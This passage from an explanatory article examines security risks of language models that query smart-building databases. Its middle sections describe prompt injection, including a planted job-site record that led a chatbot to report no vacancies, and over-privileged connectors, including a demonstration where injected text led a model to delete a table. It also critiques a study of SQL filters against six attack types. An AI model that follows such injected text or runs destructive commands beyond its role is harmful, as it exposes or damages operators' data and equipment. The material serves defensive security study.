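# Security risks of language models in sensor networks and building systems

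## How a language model comes between people and building data

Large buildings record far more sensor data than the people who run them can easily use. For decades, anyone who wanted a figure from it read a prepared screen or asked a specialist to write a database query. Since about 2023, researchers and vendors have been putting large language models (the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, which takes in and produces text) between people and the data, so that people can ask questions and get answers in everyday language. In some of these systems, the model can also change a temperature setting or switch on a machine.

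The wider field is called the Artificial Intelligence of Things, or AIoT. It covers networks of sensors and controllable devices in which AI models interpret the data or choose the devices' actions, including those in smart homes, factories and office towers. The survey *Artificial Intelligence of Things* (2024) divides the subject into sensing, computing, and networking and communication. *CrowdTransfer* (2024), a paper on sharing knowledge among such devices, divides it by whether the computing happens in small processors inside the devices, in nearby "edge" computers, or in the cloud. Language models are large and run mainly in the cloud, as Khatiwada, Hopper and colleagues note in *Large Language Models in the IoT Ecosystem* (2025), so a question about a nearby room may be processed in another city.

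### From the sensor to the database

A building management system is the software and controllers that monitor and run a building's heating, ventilation, lighting, access and alarms. *Context-aware LLM-based AI Agents for Human-centered Energy Management Systems* (He and Jazizadeh, 2025) divides the energy side of such a system into four parts: sensors and meters, the networks that join them, the storage and analysis of data, and a control layer with screens for people.

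A temperature sensor in an office sends its reading to a controller, a small computer that compares the reading with a setpoint (the target temperature) and opens or closes a valve or an air damper. This control loop works without a database or a language model. The controller also sends the reading over the building's network, often using BACnet, a communication standard for building controllers and sensors. A server then records the sensor, time and value in a database. Engineers call each such value or setting a point, and a large building can have tens of thousands of them, according to Climate Control News' *Adding AI layer to BMS* (2026).

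Commands travel in the opposite direction from readings, going from a screen to the server, then to the controller and the valve. Someone who abuses the command path can move equipment, whereas abusing the reading path lets them learn things or mislead people.

People usually see building data through a dashboard, which shows alarms, graphs over time and controls for setpoints. He and Jazizadeh observe that dashboards tend to suit experts and explain little. A developer writes the query behind each screen in advance, and the user only supplies a date or picks a floor from a menu.

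### One question, step by step

Suppose a facility manager wants to know which rooms on the third floor were above 26°C yesterday, and no screen shows it. The manager types the question, and the software combines it with the database's schema to build a prompt, the text that goes into the model. The schema describes the database's tables, columns, data types and links. The model needs it because its training can't supply the name of this particular building's temperature column. The baseline system in *SecureMCP* (Kim and Yoo, 2026) also includes some sample values from the tables in the prompt.

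From this the model writes a query in SQL, the language in which people and programs query relational databases. Engineers call the step text-to-SQL. For a simple invented schema the result might look like this:

```sql
SELECT room.name, MAX(temperature.value) AS highest
FROM temperature
JOIN room ON room.id = temperature.room_id
WHERE room.floor = 3
  AND temperature.read_at >= CURRENT_DATE - INTERVAL 1 DAY
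  AND temperature.read_at < CURRENT_DATE
GROUP BY room.name
HAVING MAX(temperature.value) > 26;
```

A separate program called a connector logs in to the database, runs the query and returns the rows. The connector is often a server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the AI company Anthropic introduced in November 2024 for connecting models to outside tools and data. Simple systems show the user the rows unchanged. Others put the rows into a second prompt, and the model writes an answer from them, such as "Two rooms passed 26°C, and the warmer one reached 27.4°C."

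This can go wrong even without an attacker. The query above counts a room that reached 26.1°C for one minute. The manager may have meant the daily average, and a manager who doesn't read SQL has no easy way to notice the difference. Lee, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Question-Answer Framework for Sensor-driven HVAC System Interaction*, tested a text-to-SQL model on a year of data from three rooms of a real building, using 80 questions that heating and ventilation experts had paired with correct SQL. When the questions came in everyday wording, fewer than 40% of the queries returned exactly the right result, even though the prompt explained how everyday terms mapped to column names. Overcomplicated SQL was the most common cause. The model also repeatedly failed to exclude missing readings, which faulty sensors produce all the time. It had eight billion parameters, which is small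 by 2026 standards, so the percentage is probably out of date, but the questions are still ambiguous.

### Three designs, and how far each has spread

Kim and Yoo's baseline, like the system just described, writes one query per question. A model called Qwen3-8B writes the query, and a MySQL database runs it with no check in between.

Some questions, such as "Why was the third floor so warm?", need several queries, first for temperatures, then for valve positions, then perhaps for the weather. A data agent is a model-driven system that answers such questions by planning and running several queries and programs in turn. Lee and colleagues, at Yonsei University and LG Electronics, built one called JARVIS. One model turns the user's request into a plan, working backwards from a template of the expected answer. An agent then fetches data with SQL, does the arithmetic in Python and has a general-purpose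 model write the reply. Unusually, the planning model fills in parameters instead of writing SQL freely, and ordinary rule-based code assembles the statement. Lee and colleagues chose this design for reliability, but it also affects security, because the database can receive only the kinds of statement that this code can produce.

The remaining design lets the model operate equipment. He and Jazizadeh built a prototype for homes and tested it with 120 requests on data from four real households. It answered 86% of device-control requests accurately, 77% of energy-analysis requests and 49% of cost estimates. The device-control accuracy is good for a prototype but too low for a heating plant, because about one command in seven would go wrong even without an attack. Khatiwada and colleagues describe two earlier home assistants, SAGE and Sasha, which turn a request as vague as "make it cozy" into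 a series of device commands.

*Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems* (Neubauer, Hong and colleagues, 2026) is the best account of the research on commercial buildings. It reviews 66 peer-reviewed studies, dating from 2023 to March 2026, on the use of language models in heating, ventilation and air conditioning (HVAC). Four reached the pilot stage, none reported sustained operation, and the reviewers judged none ready for industry to adopt now. In the most advanced case, Office-in-the-Loop, a model received heat maps of a real office, sensor data and occupant feedback, and issued temperature setpoints. The system ran for about seven and a half weeks in two periods and cut energy use by 47.9% when the model worked alone.

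Products have moved faster than journals, as Neubauer and colleagues acknowledge. *Noda Launches Agentic AI for Commercial Building Operations* (Russo, 2026) reported one launch in July 2026, which the vendor aimed at the shortage of building engineers. In October Honeywell introduced Forge Cognition, whose AI agents explain conditions in a facility and "autonomously coordinate actions" across its existing systems. *AI platform for facility operations* (Climate Control News, 2026) reports a pilot at NVIDIA's Voyager campus. A month later Honeywell added AI products for building automation, fire safety and security, which *AI-powered building operations* (Climate Control News, 2026) describes as steps from automation to autonomy. R-Zero signed up 5.5 million square feet of buildings in about three months for an AI layer on top of existing management systems, but such a layer needn't contain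 a language model, so the figure isn't necessarily evidence of language model adoption.

In late 2026, developers can use off-the-shelf parts to build systems that answer questions about building data, while equipment run by language models is mostly still being piloted or launched. Much of the security evidence therefore comes from test databases.

### The IoT-SQL benchmark

Pavlich, Ebadi and colleagues assembled one of those test databases, IoT-SQL, at the University of Texas at San Antonio over a year and a half by joining two older collections (*Beyond Text-to-SQL for IoT Defense*, 2024). The building data come from 255 sensors in 51 rooms on four floors of a university building, which measured temperature, humidity, carbon dioxide, light and motion. The network data are 239,398 rows of traffic logs from IoT-23, a public set of recordings of internet-connected devices, with each connection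 labeled as harmless or part of an attack. Together they fill 12 tables with 173 columns. (Kim and Yoo, who use the same benchmark, count 11 tables.) The sensors and the logged devices were never in the same building, so the database is a plausible composite of what a smart building might hold.

The data come with 10,985 pairs, each an English question with the SQL that answers it. Pavlich and colleagues generated 10,000 from 27 templates, and six researchers reworded the questions by hand to make them sound less mechanical. Student researchers wrote the other 985 from scratch. More than a thousand questions involve dates and times, as a question about "yesterday" does. Earlier benchmarks mostly lacked such questions.

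Pavlich and colleagues scored models on logical accuracy, the share of queries whose SQL exactly matches the reference, and execution accuracy, the share that return the same result as the reference. Given 64 worked examples, GPT-3.5 reached 84.1% execution accuracy but only 17.7% logical accuracy, so it often got the right result with SQL that differed from the reference. Their best small model, which they had also trained to recognise malicious traffic, reached 95.6% execution accuracy and 85.1% logical accuracy.

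Neither score measures safety. The benchmark has no users with different permissions, and a model earns full marks for exposing every device address in the building if its SQL is correct. Pavlich and colleagues also concede that an inefficient query can pass on execution accuracy, so a query that reads a whole table to find ten rows scores the same as one that finds them directly. Researchers who want to use IoT-SQL to study attacks have to add user roles, forbidden columns and attacks.

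### What an attacker could want, and from where

Security engineers classify harm by whether it affects confidentiality, integrity or availability. Confidentiality means that only authorized people can read the data. An intruder could learn from motion readings when an office is empty, and from network logs which devices are worth attacking. Integrity means that data and settings stay correct. It is lost if someone alters the temperature history or raises a setpoint without authority. Availability means that the database, the alarms that depend on it and the ventilation work when people need them.

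What an attacker can do depends on the access they start with. An account holder, such as a tenant, a contractor or a junior employee, has a legitimate login and can type anything to the model. An outside writer has no login, but can get text into data that the model will later read. This can be as easy as submitting a repair request or sending a web request to a connected device, because a log like the one in IoT-SQL records details of the request that the sender chose. A network intruder already controls a machine on the building's network, perhaps an infected laptop, and can try to reach the connector or the controllers directly. Many of the controllers use protocols that barely check who sent a message.

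Many attacks on buildings have nothing to do with language models, and it would be misleading to count them all as risks of the model. A simple test is whether the attack would still work if a fixed dashboard replaced the model. If it would, the model has added nothing to that risk. The following examples apply this test to a few attacks against the manager's building.

| Attack | Against a well-built dashboard | Risk the model adds |
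| --- | --- | --- |
| A thief logs in with the manager's password and reads the temperatures | Works | None |
| A network intruder sends a command straight to a controller | Works | None |
| A tenant with an account asks for device addresses that no screen displays | Fails: no query for them exists | Yes |
| An outside writer's repair request contains text that changes the manager's answer | Fails: the screen prints the text as text | Yes |
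| An account holder keeps the database busy with requests | Works in part: each page load has a known cost | Yes, if one request can cost far more |

The test assumes a well-built dashboard, but real dashboards have vulnerabilities, and nearly every attack succeeds against a bad enough one. The test also leaves out the language model's benefits. The dashboard couldn't answer the manager's question, and some of the added risk comes with the ability to answer it.

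In *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation*, Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian (2026) examined the classic web application flaws one by one. They found that a language model usually leaves the underlying flaw unchanged but opens a new route to it, carrying an attacker's influence into components that trust the model's output. For example, a dashboard's database login may have excessive privileges for years without causing harm, because none of the dashboard's prepared queries abuses them. If a language model is given the same login, an attacker can reach those privileges through the model.

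The risks above come from attacks on or through the building's own model. Attackers who use AI to break into devices are a separate danger. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) gives the example of small models that could soon copy themselves across cheap connected devices.

### Why the dashboard comparison so often fails

The model writes a new query for each request that a user types. A dashboard with forty screens has perhaps a few hundred queries behind it, and a careful developer can test every one for what it reveals and how long it takes. The possible queries in a text-to-SQL system can't all be listed in advance, because they include anything that the schema permits and a user can describe. JARVIS falls between the two, since its builder limits the forms that a statement can take.

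The model receives instructions and data together in one stretch of text, which includes the developer's rules, the manager's question, the schema and the rows from the database. Prompt injection exploits this with text that makes the model follow an attacker's instructions. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types the text into the request, as an account holder could. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides it in material that the model reads for some other purpose, which an outside writer can do.

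The name "prompt injection" recalls SQL injection, a much older attack, but the resemblance is misleading. In SQL injection, a program pastes what a user typed into a query, and the database runs part of that text as a command. Developers prevent this with parameterised queries, which fix the statement beforehand and leave slots for the user's input. The database treats whatever fills a slot as a value, never as a command. David C argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, that language models have no equivalent. A model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, with no built-in boundary between commands and data. Developers can mark some text as data or train the model to give it less weight. Both help, but David C doubts that either will ever prevent the attack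 completely.

Parameterised queries also don't work as a defence for text-to-SQL, because they need a statement fixed in advance and the model writes the statement itself. Even a perfectly maintained database will run the model's SQL, because it is valid and arrives through an authorised connection.

Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian describe an experiment by Pedro and colleagues that shows how little an attacker needs for indirect prompt injection. The attacker added one record to a job-listing site's database. The record had no effect until a user asked the site's chatbot for vacancies. The model then read it with the other records, treated its text as an instruction, and could be made to report that there were no vacancies. In a building, the record might be a fault note and the false answer might be that no alarm is active. With Office-in-the-Loop, the prompt includes occupants' feedback and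 the output is a setpoint, so there are few steps between a stranger's text and a physical change. Neubauer and colleagues found that few of the designs they reviewed check where such text comes from.

David C advises designers to treat the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a helper that has more authority than the people who can influence it and that nobody can fully protect from being misled. Designers should therefore limit what the model can do. David C quotes a rule from an exchange between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. In the running example, once a contractor's fault note enters the prompt, the model should have no more access than the contractor.

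The connector between a language model and a building's database typically logs in with one account that has broad permissions. It authenticates once and sends every later query under that account, whoever asked. In Kim and Yoo's example, a network administrator may need raw device addresses to investigate a threat, while a facility manager should get only summary figures from the sensors. If both send their questions through one connector with one login, the database applies the same permissions to both.

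Ma, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *MAP*, measured how much access these logins get. From 10,862 public MCP servers, they selected those that connect to SQL databases and examined the code of 254. In 207 of them (81.5%), the setup instructions called for more access than the code needed. Forty-seven called for complete control of the database, although the code in 31 of those could only read and add rows. Forty-six had working credentials written into their public code. These are general-purpose connectors, and an installer can ignore the instructions and grant less access, so the figures reflect what developers recommend rather than what runs in any building. Still, a facilities team that follows the instructions will usually create an account with more access than the connector needs.

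In a demonstration, Ma and colleagues gave an administrator's login to a connector meant only for reading reports. Misleading text in its context led the model to choose a destructive command, which deleted a table of user names and email addresses. The audit log recorded the deletion as an ordinary action by an authorised account.

A single shared login is more dangerous behind a language model than behind a dashboard. Dashboards often use one too, but their prepared queries never use the login's extra permissions. With a language model, anyone who can influence the prompt can influence the query, and so may be able to use those permissions.

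The obvious remedy is to give each role a separate account with minimal permissions. Ma and colleagues accept this as a strong baseline, though it takes coordination that many installations lack. They propose a guard on the database's host machine that sets a maximum permission level for each connector (read only, write, or administer) and blocks any statement that exceeds it. In their tests, the guard blocked every forbidden combination, added 28 microseconds to the average query and cut median throughput by 13.6%. It would have prevented the table's deletion, but it would not stop a facility manager's read-only connector from reading the network logs, because it restricts only the type of operation, and the database's own permissions still determine which tables the connector can access.

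## An experiment on a smart-building database: six attacks and five filters

A guard that limits a connector to reading, writing or administering does not control which data a reader can reach. In May 2026, Kim and Yoo of the Seoul company Data Science Lab published a test of SecureMCP, a system that puts a finer check in the same place, between the model and the database. It applies role-based access control (rules that fix which tables, columns and operations each job role may use) to every query the model writes, and adds four more filters after that. Kim and Yoo count more than two hundred studies on making models write SQL more accurately, but fewer than five on controlling whether the SQL should run.

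### The roles and the questions

Kim and Yoo loaded the IoT-SQL data into a MySQL database and had Qwen3-8B write the queries, at a setting meant to give the same SQL for the same question. They then ran two versions of the system, the unchecked baseline and SecureMCP, which puts the same SQL through the filters before running it.

The researchers cleaned the benchmark's 2,197 test questions and kept 1,900. They marked eight columns as sensitive: the address and port at each end of a network connection, the hardware and network addresses of devices, the domain names that devices looked up, and the web hosts they contacted. They invented four job roles with read-only access and different rights to these columns and the tables around them.

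| Role | Tables the role may read | Access to sensitive columns | Harmless questions allowed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Network administrator | All 11 | Full | 87.6% |
| Auditor | Four network logs | None | 54.4% |
| Sensor engineer | Sensor readings, devices, weather | Device addresses, by direct lookup only | 22.8% |
| Facility manager | Sensor readings, devices, weather, buildings | Counts and averages only | 17.6% |

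The last column is a result of the experiment. Each role put all 1,900 questions to the system, including many unrelated to the job, so a low figure for the facility manager mostly reflects the policy working as intended. Kim and Yoo used a program to label which questions each role should get answered. It compared the tables, columns and operations in the benchmark's reference SQL with the role's permissions. SecureMCP's decisions matched these labels for 87.6% to 96.6% of questions, depending on the role. If the labelling program and the filter misread complicated SQL in the same way, some shared mistakes will count as agreement.

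The table names will confuse anyone who wants to repeat the work. Pavlich and colleagues describe a separate table for each type of sensor, but the roles above refer to a single table of readings and to tables for devices, weather and buildings. Kim and Yoo say they describe the schema "in domain terms", so the names may be shorthand.

### Five filters in a row

A query has to pass every filter. If one rejects it, the process ends, the user gets a message denying access, and a log records which filter rejected the query and why. Suppose an auditor asks how many connections lasted longer than a minute.

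The role check comes first. It lists the tables, columns and operations in the SQL and looks each one up in the auditor's permissions. This query reads the duration column of the connection log, so it passes. If the auditor had also asked for the device addresses, the filter would have refused the query because of those columns.

The next filter is a gate on the number of rows a query is expected to examine. Without running a query, MySQL can describe how it would carry it out and estimate how many rows it would examine. The gate requests this plan and refuses the query if the estimate is above 500,000 rows.

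The remaining three filters come with mysql-mcp-server-sse, an open-source connector that Kim and Yoo built on. The pattern filter searches the SQL text for a list of dangerous constructs, including commands that attach the results of a second query, read or write files on the server, or make the database wait. It also rejects malformed SQL and anything longer than 2,000 characters.

The fourth filter sorts statements into risk tiers. A simple read is low risk. A read with another query nested inside it is medium risk, as is a limited insertion of new rows. Changing or deleting rows that match a condition is high risk. Deleting whole tables, changing the database's structure, granting permissions, making unconditional changes, and sending several statements at once are all critical. Kim and Yoo set the filter to allow only the low tier, so it refuses nested queries even when they only read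 data.

The last filter, database isolation, confines the connector to one named database. It blocks requests to list other databases or read the server's system tables, which hold user accounts and descriptions of every table.

All five filters follow fixed rules, which Kim and Yoo chose so that the same SQL always gets the same decision and an investigator can see which rule produced it. They also argue that the filters add little delay compared with the model. This is plausible, but they report no timings.

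### Six ways to misuse a question

Kim and Yoo made 2,400 attack questions by taking 400 of the harmless questions and adding an extra instruction to each, once for each of the six types of attack. They linked each type to risks in a list from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation whose rankings many security teams use as a checklist. The right-hand column below gives a closer match from the 2026 edition of that list. It omits prompt injection, which applies to all six types.

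| Attack | What the added text requests | Kim and Yoo's OWASP numbers | Closest other risk in the 2026 list |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Privilege escalation | Protected columns, such as device addresses | 1 and 2 | Sensitive information disclosure (2) |
| Schema disclosure | The names of the database's tables | 1 and 6 | Sensitive information disclosure (2) |
| Added results | Rows from another table, such as user accounts | 1 | Sensitive information disclosure (2) |
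| Resource-heavy query | A needlessly large result, for instance by joining a log to itself | 1 and 4 | Unbounded consumption (6) |
| File access | The contents of a file on the server | 1 and 6 | Excessive agency (3) |
| Destruction | Deletion of tables or their contents | 1 and 4 | Excessive agency (3) |

Each of the six attack types had three wordings, so the 2,400 questions contain only 18 different attack texts. All 18 are direct prompt injections by someone with an account. The experiment did not test text hidden in a device log for the model to read, which is the attack open to outsiders.

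The word "injection" is also debatable, because Kim and Yoo mention no instruction in the prompt about what an auditor may see. If there was none, a model that writes SQL for a requested extra column is doing its ordinary job, and the attacker has no rule to override. The experiment is still a fair test of the filters, which have to stop forbidden SQL wherever it comes from. It is weaker evidence of how easily an attacker could get a model to ignore a developer's rules.

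### The numbering in OWASP's list

The OWASP numbers in the paper come from two editions. Kim and Yoo cite the 2025 list, and their numbers for sensitive information disclosure (2) and excessive agency (6), which means giving a model more functions, permissions or independence than it needs, match it. But their number for denial of service (4) matches OWASP's *Top 10 for LLMs and Gen AI Apps 2023-24*. In the *2025 Top 10 Risk & Mitigations for LLMs and Gen AI Apps*, number 4 is data and model poisoning, and excessive use of resources is number 10, under the new name "unbounded consumption".

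The numbers changed again in August 2026, after the paper came out. According to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*, prompt injection still comes first, followed by sensitive information disclosure, excessive agency, supply-chain risks, data or model poisoning, unbounded consumption, misinformation, hidden context exposure, weaknesses in vectors and embeddings (lists of numbers that represent text in searches), and improper output handling. The paper uses number 6 for schema disclosure, but that number now refers to unbounded consumption, so it is safer to identify the risks by name.

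Resource-heavy SQL fits the OWASP list only loosely, even by name. *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption* includes resource-intensive queries, but it means inputs whose complicated language takes the model a lot of computing. In this attack, the model does a normal amount of work, and the heavy computing happens in the database. Limiting how many questions each user can send, as OWASP recommends for this risk, won't help much if a single question is enough for the attack.

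Schema disclosure is also hard to classify. The 2026 edition lists a separate risk, hidden context exposure, which covers material that developers give the model but don't mean users to see. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* names system prompts and tool schemas as examples. A database schema in the prompt would belong there. But in this experiment, the attacker asks for the table names through a new query to the database. An attacker who wants only the schema has other methods, such as piecing it together from the model's answers.

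Kim and Yoo leave out improper output handling, the risk that best describes their baseline. The term means passing on a model's output without enough checking, and their baseline runs any SQL the model writes. OWASP ranked the risk fifth in 2025 and tenth in 2026.

The ranking is partly a matter of judgement. Prompt injection would not have made the 2026 list on recorded incidents alone, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. OWASP says few clean cases become public because security teams work hard to prevent such attacks. That may be right, but the count would also be low if the attacks were rare. The case for excessive agency, which rose from sixth place to third, is firmer. In OWASP's (2026) announcement of the new edition, Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity calls it the risk on which expert opinion and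 the incident record match most clearly.

OWASP's main advice on prompt injection is to expect attackers to mislead the model and to limit what the model can do, which is much the same as David C's advice. SecureMCP is an attempt to apply this advice to a building's database.

### What the filters let through

Kim and Yoo ran all 2,400 attacks in the auditor's role. In 72.5% of them, the model's SQL showed signs of the added instruction. SecureMCP blocked 1,976 attacks, or 82.3%, and let 424 through. In 342 of those 424, the model had left the attack out of its SQL, so there was nothing dangerous to stop. The other 82, or 3.4% of all attacks, were real failures in which the model's SQL reflected the attack and passed all five filters.

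The 3.4% is hard to interpret because it is the number of failures divided by all attacks, including those that never reached the SQL and so couldn't test a filter. The last column below divides the failures by only the attacks that reached the SQL, a calculation that Kim and Yoo don't make.

| Attack (400 of each) | Taken up by the model | Blocked | Taken up and passed | Failures per attack taken up |
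| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Resource-heavy query | 161 | 252 | 31 | 19.3% |
| Privilege escalation | 320 | 331 | 31 | 9.7% |
| Schema disclosure | 180 | 272 | 14 | 7.8% |
| Added results | 293 | 331 | 3 | 1.0% |
| File access | 389 | 393 | 2 | 0.5% |
| Destruction | 397 | 397 | 1 | 0.3% |
| All | 1,740 | 1,976 | 82 | 4.7% |

Once the model had written them, nearly one in five resource-heavy queries got through, compared with about one in four hundred destructive commands. An auditor would have no apparent reason to delete a table, so a simple rule catches that command. A resource-heavy query is harder to catch because it has the same parts as a legitimate one and differs mainly in how much work it causes.

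Kim and Yoo found that the privilege escalation failures occurred because their role check sometimes did not correctly identify the columns an SQL query would return. This could happen when a query gave a table or column a temporary name, or asked for every column without naming any, particularly when one query was nested inside another. They propose better parsing, which should reduce these failures.

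The 14 schema disclosure failures are less clear. Kim and Yoo describe them as overly broad reads of permitted tables, such as fetching the whole log of transferred files, and say that the queries contained no explicit command to list the schema. But they give such commands as the signs of this attack, so either they also used signs they don't list or they classified the queries loosely. Either way, the 7.8% doesn't measure how often attackers obtained the schema.

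The experiment measured the SQL rather than any damage it did. The test program ran only the first statement of each query, so a deletion placed after it never ran, even in the unprotected baseline. This is also why the baseline still answered 53.2% of the questions correctly under the destruction attack. Kim and Yoo report how many attacking queries ran without error (88% of those requesting files, for example), but such queries can still return nothing of value, and the paper doesn't report how often queries returned protected data.

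### How much of the 82.3% was detection

SecureMCP blocked 45.6% of harmless questions asked in the auditor's role, because the auditor may read only four tables and none of the sensitive columns. If an attacker adds an attack to a question about room temperatures, SecureMCP will refuse the question because the auditor may not read temperatures. At that rate, the filters would have blocked about 1,094 of the 2,400 questions even if none had contained an attack. Kim and Yoo report the 45.6% in their results for harmless questions but don't subtract it from the 82.3% or compare the two.

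The model ignored 660 of the attacks, so the SQL in those cases should be about as harmless as the original question. SecureMCP still blocked 318 of them, or 48%, close to the 45.6% for harmless questions. About one in six of the 1,976 blocks therefore stopped a query that contained no attack by the paper's own measure.

The filters blocked 1,658, or 95%, of the 1,740 attacks that the model acted on. The 82.3% figure understates their performance in one respect, because it counts as misses the 342 harmless queries that they let through. But many of the 1,658 blocked attacks were also attached to questions the auditor wasn't allowed to ask, which made them easy to stop for a reason unrelated to the attack.

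A sharper test would use only questions that the role may ask. Kim and Yoo don't report results for those questions separately, but we can make a rough estimate. If the model took up attacks equally often on permitted and forbidden questions, and if 54.4% of the 400 sampled questions would have passed on their own, then about 950 of the attacks that the model took up were attached to permitted questions. Eighty-two failures out of 950 is nearly 9%. For resource-heavy queries alone, the same estimate gives 31 out of about 88, or around a third. Someone with the logs could easily check both assumptions. These rates are probably more useful to a building operator, since an attacker with an auditor's account would quickly learn to start from a permitted question.

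The logs also show which filter made each block, though these counts also need careful interpretation. The role check made 1,556 blocks, the pattern filter 248, the risk tiers 171, the row gate one, and database isolation none. Kim and Yoo conclude that role rules alone would have blocked 64.8% of the attacks and that the other filters add 17.5 percentage points.

That is a sound statement about what the later filters add to the role check. The logs don't show what the role check adds to the later filters, because a query refused by the first filter never reaches the others. For instance, a request for user accounts from a system table breaks the auditor's rules, matches a forbidden pattern and violates database isolation, but the refusal is credited only to the role check. Kim and Yoo did not run the existing connector's three filters by themselves, so their data don't show how much the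 role check improves on a connector that anyone could already download.

For most of the attacks the improvement may be small, since added results, file access and destruction all produce distinctive SQL. The role check probably matters most for privilege escalation. A request for a forbidden column of a permitted table is a simple read with no suspicious pattern, and none of the other four filters checks which columns a query returns. SecureMCP stopped 289 of the 320 such attacks that the model acted on. Even allowing for the questions that would have failed anyway, this is the study's best evidence for filtering SQL by role.

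### Why the row gate stopped one query

Kim and Yoo meant the row gate to stop the resource-heavy attacks, but it blocked only one query of any type. They attribute this to a threshold that is too high for the smaller tables an auditor can read. By their figures, the threshold is too high even for the whole database, which they list as having 239,398 records, less than half of the 500,000 rows that trigger a refusal.

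The database probably has more than 239,398 rows. Pavlich and colleagues give that figure for the labelled rows of network traffic they used to train and test their detector, and it doesn't include the sensor readings. *IoT-SQL Dataset* (Pavlich, Ebadi and colleagues, 2025) also lists the database and the labelled traffic as separate files. Some tables might therefore exceed the threshold, but the gate almost never triggered, which suggests that few of the queries reaching it came close to the threshold.

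Joins may be a bigger problem than the threshold. When a query joins a table to itself without a condition, the database pairs every row with every row, including itself, so a log of 239,398 rows produces about 57 billion pairs. MySQL's plan doesn't necessarily show that total. It estimates the rows for each table in the join, and the reader has to multiply the estimates. Kim and Yoo say only that their gate extracts the estimated row count. If the gate takes the largest estimate, it gets about 239,000 rows, and if it adds the two, it gets about 479,000, which is still under the limit. Either mistake would explain the result, but this is a guess without the code.

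Kim and Yoo propose replacing the fixed threshold with a percentage of each table, so that the gate would refuse any query expected to read more than that share. This would catch more full reads of small tables. It would also refuse some reasonable queries, such as one for the average length of all connections, and it would miss self-joins if the gate checked each table separately.

The count of successful resource-heavy attacks may be too low. Kim and Yoo decided whether the model had taken up such an attack by checking whether the new SQL had lost a filter from the original, such as a restriction to one day. But their example of this attack asks for a self-join, which a model can add while keeping every filter. If they looked for no other sign, they would have counted such a query as ignored. They classed 117 of the 148 resource-heavy attacks that SecureMCP let through as ignored by the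 model, and some of these may have succeeded. SecureMCP's true number of failures therefore lies between 31 and 148 out of 400. The 40.2% uptake for this type, the lowest of the six, may also be too low.

### What harmless users lose

Kim and Yoo conclude that SecureMCP's enforcement doesn't reduce accuracy for authorised queries. Among the harmless questions that SecureMCP allowed, the model's SQL returned the right result for 65.1% to 76.4%, depending on the role, compared with 63.8% for all questions in the unprotected baseline.

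The comparison can't really support this, because the filters either pass a query unchanged or stop it, so they can't make an allowed query less accurate. The differences between roles come from which questions got through. Kim and Yoo themselves suggest that the sensor engineer's 76.4% is high because the filters removed the harder questions.

The main risk of the filters is that they refuse questions they should allow. The network administrator's results show how often this happens, because this role may read every column of every table and any refusal of a harmless question is therefore a mistake. SecureMCP refused 12.4% of the 1,900 harmless questions, or about 236. The share answered correctly fell from 63.8% to 58.6%, a loss of about 99 correct answers.

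A more likely cause of the imperfect decisions on the administrator's queries is the risk filter, which Kim and Yoo set to refuse all nested queries. They mainly blame queries that ask for every column at once, since these may include forbidden columns, but that can't be the main reason here because the administrator has no forbidden columns. Pavlich and colleagues deliberately included nested queries in the benchmark, and questions such as which rooms were warmer than average often need them. An operator could also allow the medium tier, but the connector puts limited insertions of new rows in that tier, so the operator would then have to rely on the role check to keep the system read-only.

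Accuracy is a separate reason for caution. In three of the four roles, about a third of the answers that reached users were wrong, largely because of the model. A smaller model that Pavlich and colleagues had trained on the benchmark's questions did far better on the benchmark's full test set. *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (Dave, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) gives 81.67% as the best published result on BIRD, a broader benchmark that covers 95 databases. A better model would give harmless users better answers, but it might also turn more of the attackers' requests into working SQL.

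### Untested conditions and other designs

Kim and Yoo acknowledge most of the limits of their study. They tested one small model on one dataset, and they tested the attacks against only one role. They wrote the attacks themselves from fixed templates, so the results give little evidence about an attacker who reads each refusal and tries something else. Fixed rules can also miss attacks that nobody anticipated.

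That last limit matters because the study leaves out the network administrator, whose account a thief would most want. The check on tables and columns permits this role everything in the building's database, so protection would depend almost entirely on the other filters. Among the roles that were tested, Kim and Yoo call the auditor the most restrictive, and it is the only one barred from all eight sensitive columns, but the system refused far more questions from the sensor engineer and the facility manager.

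Kim and Yoo compare SecureMCP with several existing connectors without testing them. Postgres MCP Pro can examine a query's plan but offers only two access modes. Microsoft's SQL MCP Server has role-based permissions, which an administrator sets in a configuration file, but works only with Microsoft's SQL Server. Kim and Yoo conclude that no existing connector controls model-written SQL by role at the level of tables and columns.

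The more obvious alternative is a separate database account for each role, which Ma and colleagues accept as a strong baseline. In MySQL, an administrator can limit such an account to certain columns of certain tables. If the connector logged in with a limited account whenever an auditor asked a question, the database would refuse any query that used a device address. Renaming the column in the query would not get around this, because the database has to work out which column a name refers to before it can run the query. This would probably have prevented all 31 privilege escalation failures. The account would also have no right to delete tables, read server files or see the list of users, which would stop most of the other attacks.

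Kim and Yoo did not compare their five filters with a separate, well-restricted login for each role. Their baseline is deliberately the weakest possible system, so the study shows only that the filters are much better than nothing. SecureMCP does have some advantages over restricted logins. Its log records the reason for each refusal in terms of the role, and it can work where a connector has to share one login among all its users. The two are also easy to combine, with the database restricting access to columns and the filters checking the form of the query. But restricted logins would do little about resource-heavy queries. For example, permissions that let an auditor read the connection log also let the auditor join it to itself.

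## Reconstructing a hidden database schema from a model's answers

If the name of a door-access table is in a model's prompt, an account holder may be able to get the model to reveal it, even if the database login cannot read the table's records. This is schema disclosure, in which someone learns the names of tables and columns, their data types or the links between them without permission. An example is learning that a table has a column for badge numbers. Data disclosure exposes the records themselves, such as the fact that a particular badge opened the server room at two in the morning.

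Some prompts contain data as well as the schema, so anyone who extracts one gets some of the data too. In *ReToolSQL* (2026), a method for training text-to-SQL models, the prompt lists each column with its most frequent values, its minimum, average and maximum, and a few literal examples. The same risk applies to the sample values in Kim and Yoo's baseline, where schema disclosure was one of the six attacks.

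### Why the model has to see the schema

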